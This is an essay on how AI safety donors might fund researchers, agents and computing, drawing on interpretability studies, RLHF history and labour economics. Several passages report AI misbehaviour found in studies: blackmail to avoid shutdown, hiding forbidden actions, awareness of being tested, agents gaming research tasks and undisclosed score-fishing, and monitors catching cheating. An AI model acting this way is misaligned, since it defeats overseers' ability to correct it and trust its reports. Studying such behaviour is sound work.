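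Some organisations have tried to bring people from other fields into AI safety. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a fellowship, has recruited researchers from fields such as neuroscience, ecology and physics since 2022. One group it supported, Simplex, was founded by the neuroscientist Adam Shai and the physicist Paul Riechers. They started from a physicists' theory of what an ideal observer should keep track of to predict a random sequence. According to the theory, the observer's possible states of belief form an intricate fractal pattern for some simple sequences. In 2024, Shai, Riechers and colleagues trained small language models on such sequences and found the same pattern in the models' internal activity. This confirmed a prediction made in advance, which is rare in interpretability, but nobody has yet shown that the finding makes a large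 model safer.

### Neuroscientists and interpretability

Jack Lindsey, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience from Columbia, is the best-known brain researcher in AI safety. He was the first author of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, traced how features influenced one another as the model answered a question, and altered some features to check what they had traced. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas become active first and lead to "Austin". If researchers replace the Texas features with those for California, the model answers "Sacramento".

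Neuroscientists also study brains by altering one part to see what changes, but they can rarely do it so precisely, and they can never rerun the same brain from an identical starting point. Lindsey's co-author Nicholas Turner had previously worked on mapping the connections in brain tissue, but other leading members of the team were a mathematician, Joshua Batson, and a machine learning engineer, Emmanuel Ameisen. The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

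In October 2025 Lindsey published an experiment closer to psychology, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. He inserted the internal pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, into a model's activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. Checking people's reports about their own minds is an old problem in cognitive science, but with a model the experimenter can know the right answer because he inserted the concept himself.

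It is hard to credit such results to hiring neuroscientists, for two reasons. First, programmers can use ideas from neuroscience without working with neuroscientists. Sparse autoencoders descend from a 1996 model of the visual system by the vision scientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field, and any programmer could read their paper for free. Second, neuroscience's own methods may not be very good. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied them to a simulated 1970s chip running games such as *Donkey Kong*. They disabled one transistor at a time and found some that were essential only to *Donkey Kong*. These transistors did simple general jobs, but a neuroscientist might have concluded that they were specific to the game. The analysis revealed very little about how the chip worked. Lindsey's team can at least test its explanations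 with more kinds of intervention, but a partial explanation can still mislead.

Since then the largest interpretability teams have become less ambitious. Google DeepMind's team had found that sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler methods at recognising harmful requests. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and his colleagues on that team announced that they would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole models and would instead work directly on problems that matter for safety. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. That model often wrote that it was probably being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Lindsey and others suppressed the internal features linked to the idea of being tested and found that misbehaviour rose somewhat but stayed fairly low.

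Anthropic's interpretability team later changed its plans too. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team used to aim for a full understanding of how models work and now concentrates on research that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only that reasoning may miss misbehaviour. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. The change suggests that years of excellent work had not brought the team close enough to its original goal, but that work was not necessarily wasted, because the team uses some of the same tools in its investigations.

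### Who produced the recent results

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) best shows how mixed these teams have become. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Training older Claude models directly on similar scenarios improved their scores on that test but not their behaviour in separate audits. Training them to give good advice to people facing ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped.

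Seven of the eleven authors have well-documented backgrounds:

| Author | Training | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Jermyn | Astrophysics | Models of stars |
| Samuel Bowman | Linguistics | Tests of language understanding |
| Samuel Marks | Mathematics | Largest prize in the first round of the ELK contest |
| Jan Leike | Machine learning | Co-led Superalignment |
| Amanda Askell | Philosophy | *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* |
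| Chris Olah | No degree | Founded much of modern interpretability |
| Evan Hubinger | Mathematics and computer science | Hired by MIRI in 2019 |

People from MIRI, Superalignment, the ELK contest and the appeal for social scientists co-wrote one paper. Its author list doesn't show who suggested that a model might behave better if it understands the reasons for a rule, though that sounds like an idea from a philosopher or a teacher. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so the success may be an exception.

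Anthropic has continued to hire philosophers for this kind of work. Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was moving to help design Claude's character. He had been leading a research team at Open Philanthropy, so the field gained only the difference between what he would contribute in each job.

Physicists, mathematicians and machine learning researchers have produced at least as many well-known results as programmers and cognitive scientists, the two professions the Singularity Institute was looking for in 2004. But there are many more of them, so this doesn't show that they are better hires. If neuroscientists made up 5 percent of safety researchers and led 20 percent of the most important papers, each would be about four times as likely as an average colleague to have led one. Nobody seems to have counted these shares. The successful teams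 have all had people from different backgrounds and access to large models. A donor who funded only cognitive scientists, or only people with degrees, would have missed Olah.

Being good at current safety work also doesn't guarantee progress on the hardest part of the problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found that AI agents beat 28 experienced researchers at correcting faults that existing tests can measure. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) thinks that most current language models are pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

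### When safety hires make AI more capable

Learning from human feedback is the most successful product of early AI safety research, and also the usual example of safety research that backfired. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person repeatedly choose the better of two short clips. The person made about 900 choices in less than an hour. In 2019 Ziegler, a programmer, and colleagues applied the method to language models. In 2022 Ouyang, a cognitive psychologist, was the first author of the paper on InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, which set off the AI boom. Ziegler and Ouyang were both hired into safety-related work, and they led two of the main steps towards ChatGPT.

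Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For safety researchers, this result means that the model was doing more of what people wanted, and for companies it means that a model less than a hundredth of the size made a better product. There may be no way to get the safety benefit without the commercial one.

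Christiano defended the research in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that human feedback was the simplest way to train a model on goals nobody can write down, and that more advanced safety methods had to build on it. He also argued that companies would have developed something similar fairly soon anyway, because they had strong commercial reasons to. Without it, he thought, models would have kept becoming more powerful while looking less useful than they were, until someone found a way to use that power and everyone had to adjust at once.

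The last point is the most debatable, because a slower start to the boom would probably have reduced spending on new chips and data centres, not just delayed the surprise. The argument that the boom would have happened anyway is stronger, but it also reduces the credit the researchers can claim for making models safer. If companies would have developed the method a year later, the hires brought both its benefits and its harms forward by a year. Whether the benefits outweighed the harms depends mainly on how much use safety researchers made of that year.

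Safety hires can also increase capabilities by changing jobs. Dario Amodei, a physicist who had studied networks of nerve cells, came to OpenAI to lead its safety team and later directed the research that produced GPT-3. Tom Brown, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, led GPT-3's engineering. Both then helped found Anthropic, which has made some of the most capable models in the world. They would say that safety research needs leading models to study, and most of the experiments described above used them. But such moves may well increase capabilities more than any single method does, and a donor who pays to bring a gifted engineer into the field has no control over them.

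MIRI published little, to try to avoid such effects, because it couldn't tell in advance what kind of insight it would find. Soares illustrated this uncertainty with two pieces of mathematics. *Interval arithmetic* replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, so a length between 1.9 and 2.1 times a width between 2.9 and 3.1 gives an area between 5.51 and 6.51. It makes errors visible without making any calculation faster. If safety insights are like that, researchers can publish them freely. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to developing the programs that do.

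Other researchers can choose projects more selectively, since safety projects differ in how much they help developers. A test that catches a model inserting weaknesses into code probably adds little to what models can do, while a training method that makes models follow instructions better adds a lot. Equally skilled engineers could work on either, so a donor worried about advancing capabilities should look more closely at the project than at the person.

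## How AI agents and computing power change the comparison

Donors can now buy research labour without hiring anyone. AI agents (AI models that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision) can write software, run experiments and draft papers. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine agents did 800 hours of safety research for about $18,000, or $22 an hour. This could make an exceptional researcher better or worse value, depending on which parts of the job agents can do.

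Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, and each experiment takes 30 hours of programming and 10 hours of deciding what to test and what the result means. The researcher finishes one experiment a week. If agents do the programming at almost no cost, the researcher can finish four. A more able colleague, whose experiments are each worth twice as much, adds the value of one extra ordinary experiment a week without agents and four with them. Agents and researchers are then *complements*, because more of one makes the other more useful.

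Now suppose agents can also choose and interpret experiments as well as the ordinary researcher does, for $500 per experiment. The ordinary researcher's week is then worth only 4 × $500 = $2,000, because the employer could get the same four experiments from agents at that price. The able colleague's week is worth $4,000. Both figures fall whenever agents get cheaper, because agents and researchers are *substitutes* in this case.

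### Programming

Agents have taken over programming more than any other part of the job. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the vast majority of people he meets at leading AI companies now program entirely through AI systems.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI within a year, and the company put no limit on their use of AI tools. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2. AI accounted for only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month and estimated the effect of AI at about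 46 percent. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

Output rose by 27 percent among the less senior engineers and by about 40 percent among senior ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance. If AI multiplies everyone's output by 1.46, someone worth three ordinary programmers is still worth three, so on this evidence AI doesn't change a donor's choice between them.

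Code review became the company's bottleneck. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to read. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers covered most of the pull requests that no person reviewed. Developers didn't undo changes any more often than before, which is reassuring, but they only undo a change after somebody notices a fault.

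*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found the same kind of shortage among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tools wrote 17 times as many lines of code and recorded 2.8 times as many sets of changes, but they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and released 1.3 times as much software. New apps also appeared faster in the main app stores, but people didn't use them more.

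From this pattern Demirer and colleagues estimated the *elasticity of substitution* between AI's output and human effort, a number that says how easily one input can replace another. At 0 it can't replace it at all, and the higher the number, the more easily it can. Their estimate is 0.25. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, output is

(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of AI-written code and H is the human effort spent on everything after that, both starting at 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21. Unlimited code raises it only to 1.26, and from there the only way to double output is to double the human effort.

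So programmers who write code exceptionally fast have lost much of their advantage to those who are exceptional at seeing what is wrong with it, who are more useful than before. The older evidence on how much programmers differ is also out of date, since most of it timed people writing and debugging small programs by hand. Employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 had already noticed that experienced engineers get more out of AI tools than juniors do. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers' first suggestion to employers is to shrink teams, then move or hire people for the later stages.

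Software releases are an imperfect guide to research, because researchers often need code to work only once, for one experiment. But the code still has to test what they think it tests. A reviewer who approves changes without comment could easily miss a bug like the reversed sign that caused OpenAI's language model to learn to write obscene text in 2019.

### Research judgement

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, an agent had six days to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, with $3,000 of credit for Anthropic's models, computing time for experiments and internet access. The original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper. They clearly rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

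The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed research directions much like the original authors' own. But they tested their ideas on tiny datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their credit unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways.

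Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, used a measurable goal instead. They gave two models 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each to invent a training method, and compared the results with a recently published human method that the models had never seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran almost identical training until chance produced a better score, and neither made this clear in its write-up.

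Newer models that already knew the published method did better but still fell short of it, so the difficulty was in carrying out the idea as well as in coming up with it. The comparison is demanding, though, because Owen and Bye picked a method that had worked, and most human researchers with the same resources would probably have failed to match it too. These tests show that agents are well behind good researchers, but not that a donor would get more from an ordinary junior researcher than from agents. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real everyday tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

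Agents do much better when a program can score every attempt. Nine Anthropic agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, worked on the Superalignment team's problem of training a strong model with only a weak one to supervise it. Two researchers spent seven days on it and recovered 23 percent of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97 percent in another five days. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, the agents spent about seven times as many hours on the problem, though each hour was cheap.

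The success carried over only partly. The agents' best method recovered 94 percent of the gap on mathematics and 47 percent on coding, but it made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system. Some agents also bypassed the problem. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, so it had the strong model give that answer without using the weak one.

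People still contributed the starting points. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that agents made faster progress and ended with a better score when each began with a different suggestion, such as trying interpretability tools. Without the suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas. This is evidence that agents benefit from some expert direction, but it doesn't show that they need much. The suggestions were deliberately vague, and agents without them still did almost three times as well as the two researchers. Anthropic thinks that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. The hard part would then be designing tests that agents can't cheat.

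In the later Anthropic experiment, agents beat 28 safety researchers at correcting known faults, though each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their proposal after seeing results. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while the average human proposal closed 20 percent. But Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. The best researcher therefore seems to have come much closer to the agents than the average one did, as advocates of exceptional hires would expect.

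Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 try to correct an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours it closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version the company released. But the agents mostly refined known techniques. On sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, 98 percent of their proposals used a single published method. People had to invent that method and build the tests that measured sycophancy. Some other faults are so rare or new that nobody has built a test for them yet.

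### Mathematics after the Riemann hypothesis

Muehlhauser wanted olympiad-level mathematicians in 2012 because he expected safe AI to need a lot of new mathematics. AI can now supply some of it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out. He found the proof with Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

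If safety research needs a proof of a precisely stated theorem, a donor should now try an AI model before paying a medallist. UK AISI's open problems about debate are possible candidates, at least the ones that are stated precisely.

Stating a theorem is a separate job from proving it. Experts in number theory and Lean had already written and checked a version of the Riemann hypothesis that a computer could read, but nobody has an agreed statement of "this system does what people intend". A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the statement is the one people care about. For example, a proof that honesty always wins a debate would be of little use if it assumed a judge who never gets tired.

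It is less clear how much a brilliant mathematician adds once the statement exists. Alpöge is an exceptional hire, a junior fellow of the Harvard Society of Fellows who now works at Anthropic, according to Maier (2026) in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This took months, whereas most of the 377 results OpenAI had released in October needed a single prompt, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Alpöge could be the best example so far of AI making a gifted person more productive, or he could be one of the last mathematicians needed for a problem like this.

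*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's reaction that the methods should generalise to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky's old argument for a small team was that safety is a confusing problem, and people who are confused about a problem usually can't say what would count as solving it. AI has therefore taken over much of the work that olympiads select for. The remaining work needs someone who can turn a vague worry into a statement worth proving, someone closer to the mathematician-philosophers Muehlhauser hoped to attract. The field may not need many such people, since one good statement could keep many agents busy.

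Nobody fully understands the Riemann proof yet, and mathematicians may take years to extract its ideas. A proof that nobody fully understands might be acceptable as a safety guarantee if it proves the right statement. But researchers who don't know why a proof works will struggle to judge what happens when one of its assumptions fails in a real system.

### Computing power in place of researchers

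Most AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and a donor can pay for computing power instead of another person. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how far computing power and staff can replace each other. They compared computing power per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies switch heavily to computing when wages rise relative to its price, the two are good substitutes.

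When computing power was counted in calculations, the estimated elasticity of substitution between computing power and people was 2.58, which means that computing replaces people easily. When it was counted in experiments on models near the size of the company's largest, the estimate was −0.10, which is effectively zero and means that computing can't replace people at all.

The same history can support both conclusions, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that wages double, the price of a calculation falls to a tenth, and the largest models need 1,000 times as many calculations. Calculations are now 20 times cheaper relative to people, and companies buy far more of them per employee, so computing seems to be replacing people. But an experiment on a nearly full-sized model costs 100 times as much as before, or 50 times as much relative to people. If companies could replace such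 experiments with careful thought, they would have sharply cut the number they run per employee. If they kept running almost as many, the experiments and the employees' work must depend on each other.

Whitfill and Wu had no data on how many experiments companies ran, so they assumed that every company, in every year, spent a third as much on computing for research as for training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. They also had only 27 observations. In a post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Whitfill argue that the data behind the whole debate is less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it.

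The table shows how much depends on the answer. It assumes that people and the other input both start at 1 and count equally.

| Estimate | Elasticity | Output with ten times the other input | Gain from then doubling the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, large experiments and people | About 0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Demirer and colleagues, AI output and human effort | 0.25 | 1.26 | Nearly 100% |
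| Whitfill and Wu, calculations and people | 2.58 | 4.6 | 17% |

Whitfill and Wu's figures are about whether thinking can replace experiments, whoever does the thinking. They don't show whether agents can replace people, because Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the thinking before 2025. If thinking can't replace experiments, and agents think as well as people, there will be plenty of ideas but too little computing power to test them, so one more thinker will add little. If agents lack judgement, the same shortage makes it more important that someone with good judgement chooses the experiments.

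The estimates also come from companies trying to make AI more capable. A theorist working on debate needs very little computing power, and many safety experiments use small models. Someone who trains or tests the largest models needs a great deal, and if a donor pays only their salary, they may have to wait for computing power before they can do the work.

### How long expert direction will matter

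For now, most of the evidence suggests that cheap agents make expert direction more valuable. The developers in He's study ran short of reviewers, and the agents in Kirgis's study had reasonable ideas but couldn't tell when to abandon them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a general reason to expect this. If agents can do only some parts of research, and companies add computing power for them much faster than people, each additional agent is worth less because it has to wait for a person.

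But the human part is shrinking quickly. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol did the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Anthropic said in June 2026 that people made only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. That percentage doesn't measure how much each decision matters, though, and the choice of problem may matter more than a hundred choices that follow from it.

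*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI, which does more research with the same computing power and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share is 10 percent, an hour of human work supports ten hours of research. At 5 percent it supports 20 hours and at 1 percent it supports 100, so good human judgement becomes more valuable as the share falls. At zero, the research no longer depends on human judgement. People who think agents will make experts more valuable and people who think hires will soon matter little could therefore both be right, but about periods a few years apart.

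This favours someone who can direct agents now over a gifted student. The 2012 plan could allow for recruits who needed five to ten more years of study, but a donor who paid for that today would be betting that research will still need people in the 2030s. The case for hiring exceptional people over ordinary ones is also stronger, because if a project needs only one person to direct a hundred agents, an employer will want the best available.

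People may continue to do some of the work in safety research for longer than in other research, because developers have little reason to trust a model's assessment that its successor is safe. In Anthropic's experiments on known faults, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of agents' work. The monitor was a Claude model, and Anthropic warns that reading agents' reasoning might not reveal cheating by future agents. But a person's approval adds little if they can't follow the work. An exceptional reviewer is worth the salary only if they find faults that ordinary reviewers and AI monitors miss. An employer can test for this before hiring by planting faults in agents' work and counting how many each candidate finds.

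## What the same money buys in each use

A donor who adds $1 million to a field's salaries may get more researchers, or may just get the same researchers at higher pay. Economists predict the split from the *elasticity of supply*, the percentage by which the number of available workers rises when pay rises by 1 percent. If a field's salary budget grows slightly and the elasticity is *e*, the share of the new money that pays for extra people is

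e / (1 + e)

With an elasticity of 1, half the money pays for extra people and the rest raises everyone's pay. With an elasticity of 0.14, only about an eighth pays for extra people.

### More researchers or higher pay

Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025) estimated the 0.14 figure for American inventors in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* by matching patents from 1970 to 2019 with the stock market's valuation of them. When patents in a field became 1 percent more valuable, 0.14 percent more inventors applied for patents in that field. The increase was 0.17 percent up to 1995 and only 0.07 percent afterwards, which fits their view that researchers have become more specialised and find it harder to switch fields.

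Employers may keep most of a patent's value, though, rather than pass it on to inventors as pay. If pay rises by only 0.2 percent when patents become 1 percent more valuable, the elasticity with respect to pay is 0.14 / 0.2 = 0.7, and about 40 percent of new money pays for extra people. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also argue that established firms hire researchers partly to make them too expensive for new competitors. High pay at the large AI companies could also make researchers too expensive for safety nonprofits, even if no one intends it.

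*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that US government research spending significantly raised scientists' wages, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. It concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. If so, a programme credited with 100 units of extra research would really have produced between 67 and 77. Private firms also have to pay the higher wages, so they do less research, and a funder who looks only at its own grants won't notice this reduction.

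Supply is more flexible over a longer period. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) found that when biomedical scientists' relative pay rose by 1 percent, about 3.4 percent more students started PhDs in the field. This is consistent with the 0.14 figure because it describes only newcomers, who are a small part of the workforce. If each year's new PhDs make up 5 percent of all researchers, 3.4 percent more of them adds only 0.17 percent to the total, and only after five or more years of training. If pay stays higher for another ten years, the total rises by about 1.7 percent. The 3.4 estimate uses only twelve years of data, so it could easily be far from the true value.

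Students responded even more reliably to funded places. Each additional traineeship, fellowship or research assistantship that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded was associated with about one more new student that year. A donor who wants more people in a field might do better to fund places than to raise salaries. But Blume-Kohout and Clack found that when the NIH supported a larger share of students, fewer finished within six years. One likely reason is that the extra students were weaker.

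### When a budget doubles

Both studies of the NIH's students and staff focus on the growth of its budget from $13.7 billion in 1998 to $28.1 billion in 2004. Between 1997 and 2003 the NIH made 30 percent more new awards of its standard research grant, and the average award grew by 59 percent before adjusting for inflation, according to figures in Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* The growth in funding for these awards therefore came more from larger grants than from additional ones. Larger grants can pay for more staff and equipment as well as higher salaries. During the doubling, the number of postdocs (researchers in temporary jobs after a PhD) rose by 18 percent in the biological sciences, and the number of senior life-science faculty rose by 13 percent. Many of the new postdocs came from abroad, so laboratories could hire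 them without waiting for American students to graduate.

The trouble began when the budget stopped growing. The success rate for new grant proposals fell from 24 percent in 2003 to 16 percent in 2006. Researchers responded by submitting more proposals, which made each one less likely to succeed and gave reviewers more to read. Meanwhile, students who had started PhDs during the boom were finishing them and looking for jobs. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic posts, but by the 2000s only 20 to 30 percent could expect to.

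Freeman and Van Reenen think the NIH could have reached the same size with less waste by growing steadily, because setting up five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as setting up one. Ginther and Rosenbloom (2025), in *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions*, agree that the doubling left postdocs worse off, but find that universities that add postdocs tend to produce more research. So the extra people were useful, even though *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, found no "dramatic outpouring of high-quality research" from the money.

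AI safety may be about to repeat this. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) cites Nan Ransohoff's rough estimate that new philanthropic fortunes could support $37 billion to $100 billion of spending a year across all causes. Even 1 percent of the lower figure would be $370 million. Thousands of fellowship graduates are already looking for research posts, so donors could probably fund many more junior researchers without raising pay much. People who can lead a research programme are scarcer, and if donors all try to hire them at once, most of the money will probably go into raising their pay. Much of the new wealth is also in shares, which can fall as suddenly as the NIH's budget stopped growing.

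### Moving an established scientist

A quicker way to get senior people is to pay scientists in other fields to change subject. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, studied what this costs at the NIH, which sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for projects on a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. He recorded how close each scientist's earlier work was to a topic, how much money was on offer, and whether the scientist applied. He then inferred how much extra grant money would compensate scientists for moving further from their earlier work.

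*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) reports that scientists would expect roughly $4 million to change the direction of their work by 30 percent. According to an abstract of the 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), even a "qualitatively small" change takes four times the usual funding, an extra $1 million a year. The American Economic Association notes in its summary that scientists responded much more when a topic was already close to their own.

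Myers also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to what the NIH had asked for, but both effects faded after four to five years. A single grant to move a neuroscientist into AI safety research may likewise have only a temporary effect.

These sums are grants, not personal pay, so the funder also gets research for its $4 million. Myers (2020) found in *The Elasticity of Science* that more productive scientists tended to pursue the targeted grants, and their productivity may more than make up for the extra cost. A mathematician can also change subject more easily than someone who runs a biomedical laboratory and has specialised equipment and staff to consider. The proposal to pay Terence Tao $500,000 for half a year of alignment research was small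 by the NIH's standards, but those standards may not apply to him because he is a mathematician.

How far someone's current work is from AI safety matters more than their profession. A programmer who builds training software at an AI company could move to safety engineering with very little retraining, while a cognitive scientist who studies infants would need much more. Myers was surprised that hardly any major public funder of science pays scientists simply to change direction. AI safety has a few programmes that come close to this, including the PIBBSS fellowship.

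### People or projects

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and told him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent most of the grant on the third anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it. He later wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if the project had failed.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, tries to spare scientists that risk by choosing "people, not projects". It typically appoints investigators for five years, expects some of their ideas to fail, and gives those it doesn't renew two more years of funding to wind down. The usual NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a project described in advance. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) examines whether this difference affects what scientists produce.

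"Incentives and Creativity" compared 73 investigators appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and were mostly funded by the National Institutes of Health. It gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the HHMI investigators before their appointment. After appointment, the HHMI investigators published 39 percent more papers than expected and nearly twice as many in the most-cited 1 percent. They also changed topics more often and published 35 percent more papers that ranked lower in citations than anything they had written before.

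The difference could arise because HHMI picks people who are about to do something great. Its appointees had been unusually productive in the years just before their appointment, and no weighting can fully correct for what a panel of eminent scientists sees in a candidate. The extra failures are some evidence against this explanation, since a panel that was merely good at spotting rising stars wouldn't be expected to increase the number of failures. The timing also fits a real effect, because the two groups did about equally well for the first three years and the HHMI investigators pulled ahead only after four or five.

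HHMI also gives its investigators a lot of money, and per dollar they published no more papers than scientists on NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues point out that papers per dollar may be an unfair measure if original ideas are scarce at any price, but a donor with a fixed sum has to care about it. Funding a person instead of a project probably buys a riskier mix of work, and perhaps more of the very best work, but not more work overall.

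The delay is a drawback for AI safety, because a researcher funded this way in 2027 might show little advantage until 2031 or 2032. A donor who expects dangerous systems before then has less reason to wait. HHMI also chooses people who have already done several years of independent work, so its results are weak evidence about backing a gifted 22-year-old. Choosing well could still be worth a great deal. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) used what US researchers would give up for extra time, staff or money to estimate how productive those researchers believe they are. They found very large differences and think a better allocation of existing research budgets could be worth billions of dollars. However, overconfident researchers would inflate those differences.

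### Prices in 2025 and 2026

Almost no charity can match the highest pay offered to AI researchers. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Newspapers reported that Meta had agreed to pay one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, so $5 million would cover about a month of that researcher's pay.

Most safety researchers cost much less. In 2025 Anthropic advertised interpretability jobs at $315,000 to $560,000, not counting shares, and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, offered roughly $260,000 to $440,000. UK AISI's salaries ranged from about £65,000 to £145,000. Employers also pay for taxes, offices and management. In 2019 and 2020, before the AI boom pushed up pay, MIRI's total spending was about $335,000 per researcher per year.

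The cost of a fellowship depends mainly on how much computing it includes. MATS gave its summer 2026 fellows a stipend of $15,000 and $12,000 for computing, and also has to pay for housing, offices and staff. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week and budgets about $15,000 a month per fellow for computing, so a four-month place costs about $125,000. These figures don't include mentors' time.

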